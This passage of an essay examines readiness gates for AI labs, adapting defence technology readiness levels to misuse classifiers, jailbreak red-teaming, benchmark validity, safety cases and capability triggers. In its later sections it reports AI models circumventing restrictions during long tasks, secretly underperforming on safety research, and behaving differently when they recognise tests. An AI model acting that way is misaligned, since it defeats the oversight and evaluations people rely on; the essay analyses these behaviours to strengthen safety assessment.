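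Congress weakened this gate in December 2024. Under the current text in the United States Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the official only has to confirm that certain factors "were considered", including whether the technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment. The official must still ensure that there is enough information to justify entering development, and must send Congress a written record of the decision within 15 days. Congress amended the section again in 2025, but PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a copy of the law updated in April 2026, still lists the demonstration among the factors. On a plain reading, an official may now approve a programme even after concluding that its technology has not passed this test.

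Congress deleted the waiver at the same time, since it served no purpose once the requirement was gone. This was a loss, because the old rule allowed exceptions but made them conspicuous. A programme with undemonstrated technology can now receive the same approval as any other, and a congressional committee has to ask if it wants to know the basis for the decision.

GAO recommends a stricter standard than the law has ever set. In 2020, it recommended level 7 at the start of system development, which means a prototype working in its operational environment. It accepted level 6 where such a test is impractical, as it often is for spacecraft. NASA checks readiness at the preliminary design review, before engineers settle the detailed design. GAO reported in 2020 that most of NASA's major projects in development said they had reached level 6 by that review. The Department of Energy also used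 level 6 as its standard before approving a project's cost and schedule, and planned to recommend level 7 for projects that cost more than $750 million or were the first of their kind.

### Does the gate make programmes go better?

GAO has argued since 1999 that immature technology is a major cause of late and expensive programmes. Its guide repeats a comparison of four products from that year:

| Product | Levels of its new technologies at the start | Cost growth | Schedule delay |
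|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

Four products are weak evidence for this pattern, especially since both failures were weapons and both successes were commercial products. Weapons programmes differ from car programmes in many ways that affect cost. GAO notes that immature technology was only one of many reasons for the Comanche's troubles, along with changes to its scope and funding.

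Studies of larger samples found similar results. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes. Programmes whose technology had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. Those with less mature technology overran their development budgets by an average of 32%, their unit costs rose by 30%, and they finished 20 months late. A second study, of 37 weapon systems, found that guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns.

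This is decent evidence that programmes with mature technology go better, but much weaker evidence that a gate *makes* them go better. Ambitious programmes are more likely to need immature technology and more likely to run late for other reasons, so a gate could improve the figures just by keeping those programmes out. It could also improve the figures by moving difficult work to before the official start, when delays do not count as overruns. GAO argues that problems cost less to fix early, which is plausible, but comparing overruns does not test it. A test would have to measure the total time and money from the first research to the finished product.

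Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, whose work Olechowski and colleagues summarise, found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and a programme's performance or the quality of its system. Managers may order more assessments when they are already worried, which would hide a benefit. Another possible explanation is that people often hold assessments and then ignore them.

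The Army's Future Combat Systems programme shows how far a project can go with immature technology. It was meant to combine 14 weapon systems with an information network. Halfway through its development schedule, after five years and $12 billion, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still rated immature. Spending continued for years despite such ratings, and the Defense Department cancelled the programme in 2011.

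These studies all measure cost, delay or performance, but an AI lab would mainly want to know whether a readiness gate prevents accidents, which none of them measures.

### What the scale leaves out

The levels are ranks, like places in a race, and the distances between them vary. GAO warns that moving from level 6 to 7 may take a very different amount of effort from moving from 3 to 4. This makes an average of levels misleading. Suppose a spacecraft has nine technologies at level 8 and a parachute at level 2. The average is

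$$\frac{9 \times 8 + 2}{10} = 7.4$$

which would clear even GAO's gate at 7, although the spacecraft has no working parachute. Taking the lowest level gives the right answer here. However, it gives the same score to a programme with one laggard and a programme with ten.

A level also measures how far a technology has come, but not how hard the remaining work will be. Mankins (1998) proposed a separate scale for that difficulty in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty*. A later method, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, estimates the work needed to reach the next level, its cost and duration, and the chance that it will fail. Two technologies at level 5 can differ considerably on these measures, so a manager needs more than the level to choose between them.

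A system may also not be ready even when all its parts are. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, Raytheon, BP and Google, and sorted their complaints about the scale into 15 kinds, with integration prominent among them. A technology manager at BP with 18 years in the industry blamed many of the big mistakes on poor management of the interfaces between components. Yet a consultant in the same industry said that assessors typically rated each component without considering those interfaces.

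Brian Sauser and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology offered a remedy in 2006. They added an integration readiness level, also from 1 to 9, for each connection between two parts, and combined both kinds of level into a system readiness level between 0 and 1. In the usual version, one first divides all the levels by 9. The readiness of part $i$ within the system is then

$$S_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j I_{ij}\,T_j$$

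where $T_j$ is the readiness of part $j$, and $I_{ij}$ is the readiness of the connection between parts $i$ and $j$. A part's connection with itself counts as 1, and a missing connection counts as 0. The number $m_i$ counts part $i$ and everything connected to it. The system's score is the average of all the $S_i$.

Take a radio and an antenna that are both at level 9, with a connection between them at level 3. Each part scores

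$$S_i = \frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}}{2} \approx 0.67$$

and so does the system. The ordinary scale would have shown two perfect parts.

Unfortunately, this brings back averaging, so one terrible connection would hardly change the score of a system with hundreds of good ones. Jimenez and Mavris, cited by Olechowski and colleagues, object to the averaging and to the assumption that a part's readiness is independent of that of its connections. They would prefer to include integration in the description of each level, so that a part could not reach level 6, for example, without working with the parts it connects to. This seems better because it keeps the lowest-level rule and does not produce a decimal that looks more exact than the judgements behind it. GAO noted that several programmes had used the system score successfully, but that it had a much shorter history than the ordinary scale.

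Ratings also tend to rise when the people giving them want the project to proceed. Programme managers are judged on delivering on time and within budget, and contractors may be too optimistic when competing for a contract. GAO had heard reports that managers and developers influenced ratings for such reasons, but called them anecdotal, so nobody knows how large the effect is. Its main remedy is the independent team, but a manager who recruits that team can still choose people who are likely to agree with them.

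Some agencies use a calculator, which converts answers to a standard set of questions into a readiness level. Supporters like it because different assessors can repeat the process and compare technologies. Critics worry that people will fill in the answers without thinking. A calculator can make ratings more consistent, but it does little to correct for an assessor who answers every question generously.

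Software is harder to rate than hardware. It has no physical properties to measure, and developers change it in short cycles. Code that worked well in one product may count as a new technology in another. GAO recommends putting a software engineer on the assessment team and agreeing in advance on the evidence for each level. The experts it consulted thought a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. A lab that retrains its models every few weeks would need to repeat its assessments far more often than a submarine programme.

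## How could a lab measure whether its safeguards are ready?

A lab could rate its safeguards on a scale like NASA's technology readiness scale, but it would need different evidence for each level. People trying to defeat a safeguard can change their methods, whereas the cold and radiation that a solar panel has to survive stay much the same from one mission to the next.

### Readiness levels for machine learning

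*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to software that learns from data. It keeps nine levels and adds a level 0 for pure theory. At level 4, the software has to work on real data from the intended use, no longer just on a convenient sample. At level 6, engineers bring the code up to product standard and test it on inputs altered to mislead it. At level 8, the finished system may run in "shadow mode", processing live data while nobody acts on its results. Level 9 is monitored use. Each level ends with a review, by a panel that starts with the head of the research team and grows to include representatives of everyone with a stake in the product.

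An AI lab could adopt two of their rules unchanged: a system gets the level of its least mature component, and any change to a deployed version sends it back to level 7 or lower.

The framework has a gap, though, when the software is a safeguard. Lavin and colleagues had in mind tools such as one that picks out abnormal brain tissue in microscope images. Such a tool typically fails because a hospital changes its scanner and the new images don't resemble the ones it was trained on, not because someone is trying to defeat it. People do try to get past a misuse filter, but a filter could reach level 9 by working smoothly for millions of ordinary customers, without anyone competent having tried to break it.

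### The safeguards against one hazard

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) examined how someone with only basic scientific training might use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. It assumed that such a person would need dozens of detailed answers over weeks or months. It therefore identified the main danger as a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field and still produces useful answers.

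The routes that Anthropic considered suggest four critical safeguards:

| Safeguard | Route it closes |
|---|---|
| A classifier, a smaller AI model that blocks dangerous requests and answers as they occur | Asking the model for help, with or without a jailbreak |
| Detection and repair, through later monitoring, rewards for reported jailbreaks and searches of black markets | Reusing a jailbreak that someone else has found |
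| Vetting of customers whom the company exempts from the classifier | Posing as an exempt customer, or stealing one's access |
| Protection of the model's weights | Stealing the model and running it with no safeguards |

The table omits the model's own training to refuse such requests. Publicly known jailbreaks could defeat this training in most models of the time, so it offered little protection against anyone persistent.

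### A scale for safeguards

The scale below, which no lab uses, adapts NASA's levels to safeguards. It could supply the numbers for $R_h$, the readiness a lab has shown against a hazard.

| Level | What the lab has shown | Evidence for a misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that is still valid | None |
| 1 | A design for a stated threat | A written account of the threat and of how the classifier would stop it |
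| 2 | A prototype that passes fixed tests | It blocks a set of known attacks and lets most harmless requests through |
| 3 | A prototype that holds against opponents who adapt | Skilled attackers, paid for success and free to change tactics, cannot break it within an agreed number of hours |
| 4 | The final version, holding on the actual model | Such attackers also fail against the release version, on the new model, by every route through which anyone can use it |
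| 5 | Proven operation | Months of records show that the classifier ran everywhere, how often attackers got through, and how fast staff responded |

At level 3, the relevant environment is mostly other people. For the equivalent test of how well it protects its model weights, a lab might hire intruders to try to steal a decoy file.

The lab and its assessors would have to agree on the pass marks beforehand, including how many harmless requests the classifier may block. A classifier that blocked everything would stop every attack, but customers would not accept it. Even a good classifier flags some harmless requests. When the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, and Anthropic accepts that some legitimate users will get weaker help. A lab eager to please customers will be tempted to loosen the classifier,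 so it should record false alarms alongside blocked attacks.

### A misuse classifier from plan to operation

The non-binding plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 is at level 1. It described classifiers that would read requests and answers in real time, backed by access controls, slower monitoring and quick repair.

Anthropic then trained a prototype classifier on artificially generated examples and invited 405 outsiders to red-team it, meaning to attack it to find its weaknesses. In an estimated 3,000 hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak that produced answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the questions. In a later public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifier on the first question and four got past it on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours each on average, and none took fewer than 33.

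Whether this reaches level 3 depends on the pass mark. Only about 1% of those who answered the first question finished, but 50 hours is little for a group prepared to spend months on a weapon. Anthropic had promised to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. In 2025, it judged a numerical target infeasible and interpreted the promise as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes. It acknowledged that stricter interpretations were possible. Its interpretation may have been the best available at the time, but Anthropic settled on it in the same report in which it declared the standard met.

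The classifier that Anthropic prepared for release in May 2025 did well on fixed tests. Staff applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions, and the classifier blocked 99.7% of the resulting attempts. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of effective attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the previous version. But these are level 2 results, and the sampled answers in the robustness tests came from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The thousands of hours of human attacks had targeted earlier classifiers. Anthropic warned that the production version might be easier to break because it was smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Staff and outsiders also attacked the release version and found several jailbreaks for which the company had remedies. On a strict reading, the classifier was at level 3 when it was released, with part of the evidence for level 4.

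The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which drew on the company's August 2026 Risk Report, described a different kind of failure that then arose in operation. The classifiers were off for these chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The contractors were presumably less dangerous than the general public. Still, Anthropic had promised in 2025 to keep an inventory of where its models ran and whether the classifiers were working there, and either the inventory left these chats out or the check missed them. Levels 4 and 5 both include a question about coverage because a robust classifier doesn't help where it is turned off.

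In October 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of attacks by its automated red-teaming system with attacks by outsiders, to whom it had paid bounties between 20 April and 11 September. The automated system did strictly better than the best of the outsiders in all but one of the 24 combinations of question and classifier.

The result shows that the bounties had understated what a strong attacker could extract, so a rating that relied on them was too high. The announcement omits the absolute scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the best attacks recovered a usable protocol or only fragments of one. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the automated system had the same access as the bounty hunters. If it had more, the result is weaker evidence of what an outside attacker could do. The published evidence supports level 3 and no higher, though Anthropic may have better evidence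 that it has not released.

### Why a readiness rating expires

A classifier that stays the same might still become less ready when the model behind it changes. In the 2025 tests, Anthropic left out disguised requests that were too complex for the unguarded model to answer, which was sensible because an attack is harmless if the model can't understand the question. However, a more capable successor may understand it, and the excluded disguise then becomes a working jailbreak. Each answer that gets past the classifier may also be more useful to an attacker.

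A safeguard's readiness depends partly on how quickly the lab can repair it, because attackers improve. Anthropic noted in 2025 that classifiers of this kind were new and that jailbreakers would learn to deal with them. In its current Roadmap, the company says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. But in one experiment, it took the earlier half of about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, generated variations on them, and retrained its classifier on the variations. This cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though checking and deploying it could take days.

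The third difference from hardware is that models are increasingly likely to recognise some tasks as tests and to behave differently from how they would in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This hardly affects a test of whether people can break a classifier, but it can ruin the evidence for alignment training, because the model may behave well only because it has noticed the test. To get past level 2, a lab would need some reason to think that the model can't distinguish tests from real use, or that doing so doesn't change its behaviour.

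OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. The model could work alone for very long periods, and some staff already had monitored access to it when the misbehavior began. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it, and once published results outside the company. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

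OpenAI's restrictions didn't have to get worse to prove inadequate. They had looked adequate because earlier models gave up. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that judged whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be of low severity. After several weeks of restored access, it had seen no serious circumvention. These results are encouraging, but the replays came from known failures, and a few weeks without serious circumvention can't show how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

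OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so labs should combine testing with limited, monitored use that they can stop. Limited use resembles NASA's practice of flying a prototype before the real mission, and it is probably the only way to get some evidence. But it is a reasonable test only if the worst plausible failure during it would be tolerable. The escape of a model able to cripple a power grid would not be, so a lab could not reasonably plan to learn from one.

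A rating should name the model, the version of the safeguard and the access routes it covers. It should lapse when any of these changes, and after a fixed period even if none does. For a new model, a lab could drop each safeguard to level 3 until someone has repeated the level 4 tests, or lower if the model behaves in a new way. In 2025, Anthropic promised to reassess its argument at least once a year and to reconsider it before deploying a novel model. A year now looks long, given that bounties lasting less than five months produced results for three generations of classifier. Automated attacks that take two days make retesting after every change practical.

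### When a safety score measures ability

Paying skilled attackers is expensive, so a lab might prefer to run a few safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and watch the scores go up. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed why rising scores could be misleading. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen or so capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense. They put the scores in a table $B$, with a row for each model, and rescaled each column to have the same average and spread. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the set of weights $v$ that spread the models out as much as possible. The capability score of model $i$ is

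$$c_i = (Bv)_i$$

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues reversed the scores on safety benchmarks where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

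| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| TAP | Resisting automatically written jailbreaks | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −0.67 |
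| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general ability or with the amount of computing used in training. A lab could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model.

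The study is now history as a description of models, since the best ones in it were Llama 3 and Mixtral. As a warning, it needs some care too. A high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant, and a truthful model is safer than one that makes things up. What the correlation undermines is a lab's claim to have done special safety work. For a readiness gate, the negative figures are more worrying, because they pick out what got worse as models became more capable. (The result for WMDP is partly true by definition, since the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge against a model.)

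Their analysis of calibration shows how a measure can mix safety with ability. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, for which lower is better. One model is right 60% of the time and always says 60%, while another is right 90% of the time and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are

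$$0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$$

The second model has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate, even though both models have zero calibration error. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found further problems. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, 166 relied mainly on pass rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. For a weapons hazard, a 99% pass rate is little evidence of safety unless the lab knows what was in the other 1%.

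*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) reported tests of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, since a word such as "bias" covers many things. But a shared scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. One widely reported bias test, BBQ, asks questions that the passage leaves open, such as which of two people who go to the gym is strong. A model may guess the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy scores on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias tests.

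Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which are unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

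$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With $\pi = 0.527$, this comes to 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked as the safest of 18. The score doesn't count refusals separately, so a model can look safe because it lacks the skill to finish the task, and further training could remove that apparent safety by making the model more capable.

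Results from small samples can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

The clearest way to separate a safeguard's effect from the model's general ability is to test the same model with and without the safeguard. Anthropic did roughly this in the public challenge, where it graded successful jailbreaks against answers from a version of the model trained only to be helpful. Across all eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned 69% of the points that the unguarded ones did. Anthropic described the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, although the jailbreakers did slightly better on one question. It also noted that jailbreakers usually stopped once they had passed, so 69% probably understates what they could have scored. A useful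 comparison also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests, because Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones.

Even a perfect comparison measures only what the safeguard contributes to $R_h$, not the extra danger from the new model. If the unguarded model becomes twice as helpful to a weapon-maker, a safeguard that still removes the same share of that help lets through twice as much. The lab has to raise the required level, $N_h$, to account for this, or it will wrongly conclude that its safeguards are as adequate as before.

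### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Four ratings do not show that a hazard is under control, because the lab may have left out a fifth safeguard or misjudged what an attacker needs. A safety case supplies the argument that the hazard is under control. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie such a case to a given context, so a case for one model in one use does not cover a different model or use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as deploy.

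A case for the weapons hazard might begin with the claim that, for the next three months, no one with basic training will get serious help towards a weapon from this model through these products. The lab would divide this into one claim for each route and list the relevant safeguard, its tests and its level under each claim. It would also list every assumption and what would disprove it. This makes the argument easier to challenge, and the lab should encourage outsiders to do so.

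Anthropic's 2025 report comes close to this form. It describes seven versions of the threat and argues that each is unlikely or that the safeguards greatly reduce it. For the version it considers most important, it predicts that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. The company can compare that figure with its operating records. But the figure is reassuring only if an attacker needs weeks of help, because an attacker who could draw up a plan in one day would need a working jailbreak only once. This is the weakest part of the argument, and Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how much time an attacker would need.

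The structure of the case also determines how to combine the ratings. If every safeguard in a set $K_h$ is necessary against hazard $h$, then

$$R_h(t) = \min_{i \in K_h} L_i(t)$$

where $L_i(t)$ is the current level of safeguard $i$, after any expiry. As with the spacecraft that had no working parachute, the lowest level counts. A lab with three of its four safeguards at level 4 and the protection of its weights at level 0 has a readiness of 0 against weapon-makers.

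Averaging block rates across attack routes is misleading because attackers don't choose routes at random. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts on each of three routes and 50% on a fourth, the average is about 87%, but an attacker who finds the fourth succeeds half the time. Models that search persistently for a way around a restriction pose the same problem, even without a malicious human.

The rule can accommodate defence in depth, where a lab uses several layers of safeguards so that no single one has to be perfect. If either of two safeguards would be sufficient alone, neither is necessary, and the lab should rate the pair as one safeguard. It has to test them together, because their failures may overlap. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same attacks get past both.

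None of this determines how much evidence is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that the field notably lacks stable scientific consensus, and that some AI safety practices may undermine established ways of managing risk. An assessor can report that a classifier withstood 3,000 hours of attack, but whether society should accept that as enough for a model that could help start an epidemic is a separate judgement. The lab that wants to release the model is badly placed to make that judgement alone.

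AI models now produce some of the evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to fix bad behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Automated research closed 65% of what the company called the safety gap within 60 hours. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing this, so a lab can't assume that a model performed as well as it could when it helped test a safeguard.

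A model used to test safeguards may hold back, which weakens some kinds of evidence much more than others. If the model breaks a classifier, people can repeat the attack, and it does not matter how hard the model was trying. If it reports no weaknesses, the classifier may be strong or the model may have held back. A lab could plant known weaknesses and count how many the model reports, and could have people repeat a sample of the searches that reported none. Until the lab has done this, a model's report of no weaknesses should not raise a safeguard's level.

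## What counts as a capability advance, and how far ahead must safety be?

A lab that rates its safeguards honestly can still fall behind if it notices too late how capable its newest model is. The required readiness, $N_h$, depends on the capability the next step will produce. A readiness gate therefore needs a trigger, which is a measurement the lab uses to decide when the gate applies.

| Measure | What it counts | When the lab knows it |
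|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Before training |
| Algorithm-adjusted compute | The same, multiplied by the gain from better methods | Before training, as an estimate |
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts text it has not seen | During pretraining |
| Benchmark index | A combined score on many tests | Once there is a model to test |
| Task length | How long a task, in human working time, the model can complete | Once there is a model to test |
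| Dangerous abilities | Success at specific tasks, such as breaking into a hardened network | Once there is a model to test |
| AI's share of AI research | How much of the lab's own research its models do | After months of internal use |

None of these detects a change in how a model is used. A lab that gives an existing model internet access, or runs ten thousand copies of it at once, has made a capability advance without training anything, so the gate has to cover new permissions as well as new models.

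A gate also reverses the usual incentive. Companies normally want high scores, so critics look for inflated ones. But if a high score means months of extra safety work, a lab has a reason not to test its model thoroughly.

### Computing power

Of the possible measures of a capability advance, compute is the easiest to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. A lab also has to plan its compute in advance, so it can set a safety gate before the training run.

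In their first frameworks, the labs scheduled tests according to increases in compute, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase, OpenAI's 2023 draft required them after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for them after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month limit between tests, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without a large new training run.

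Raw compute doesn't capture those improvements, which were large by 2026. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so a gate with the same trigger would have missed most of those Claude releases.

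The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. A lab could also get around a compute limit by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by shifting compute from training to when the model is used.

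Adjusting for algorithms fixes the main omission but adds a number that is hard to pin down. If $C$ is the raw compute and $A$ is the gain in efficiency over some older method, the adjusted figure is $A \times C$. The trouble is that $A$ depends on where the lab measures it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design is worth 1.1 times the compute in a small training run and 4 times in a large one. Suppose a lab adopts the design and doubles its raw compute:

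$$1.1 \times 2 = 2.2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 4 \times 2 = 8$$

If the trigger is a fourfold increase, the lab can continue under the first calculation but must test again under the second. Davidson guesses that companies re-measure every few months, which would keep the distortion small. But a lab that wanted to avoid more testing could measure on small models. Outsiders can do a rough check using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It estimates software gains by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them.

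### What the model can do

Individual benchmarks become less useful for measuring capability advances as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that nobody can honestly score much above 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A rule that paused capability work when a model reached 95% would therefore never take effect.

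An index avoids this by combining many tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the method for an index of mathematical ability. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Researchers estimate all of these numbers together from the results, and can add harder questions when models master the old ones. Epoch AI scaled the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

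A point on the index has no fixed meaning for safety. Going from 150 to 155 might add nothing dangerous, or it might add the last skill a model needed to run a cyberattack alone. The index also depends on which tests exist, and most are in mathematics and programming. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models do better on benchmarks whose wording resembles their training text, so part of any score comes from familiarity with the wording.

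Task length has a more natural unit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This measure has no ceiling in principle, but extending it requires creating tasks that take people weeks and paying experts to do them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A 50% success rate is also an odd standard for some hazards, because a model that can steal its own weights one time in a hundred is already a serious problem if it gets a thousand attempts.

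Tests of specific dangerous abilities are closest to what $N_h$ needs, because each concerns a particular hazard. But the lab has to decide what result counts. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) collected complaints that the thresholds of the time were too loose to work as triggers. Reasonable people could disagree, for instance, about when a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. Pistillo proposed that standards bodies list precursory capabilities, the component skills of a dangerous ability, and that labs use those as thresholds instead. This would give earlier warning and leave less to interpretation, but it would still miss a danger that nobody had thought to list.

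A lab can easily lower a model's scores on all three kinds of test by allowing few attempts, providing poor tools, or no longer trying to get the model's best performance. Of the four measures Epoch AI examined, only WeirdML showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no external tools, which Epoch AI offers as one possible reason. Labs should therefore have to record how much effort they put into getting the model's best performance, and outsiders should be able to repeat the tests with more effort.

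AI's share of AI research is a measure of the process that produces the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models did the rating. The measure is valuable because a lab whose models do the research may speed up suddenly. But it depends on what "led" means, and a lab could keep the figure down by nominally putting a person in charge of every project. The figure also doesn't show whether the research goes any faster as a result.

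### The exchange over perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came. For a text of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ after reading the ones before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

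On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, learning to predict a vast body of text, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. Pachocki wants labs to compare perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. (OpenAI has since proposed shared limits that would rely on it along with other tests.)

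The measurements come from a collection of OpenAI's own source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between the first ChatGPT and the model that produced new mathematics. No one could have predicted from these numbers which abilities would appear along the way.

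The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

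Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why loss would make a poor limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
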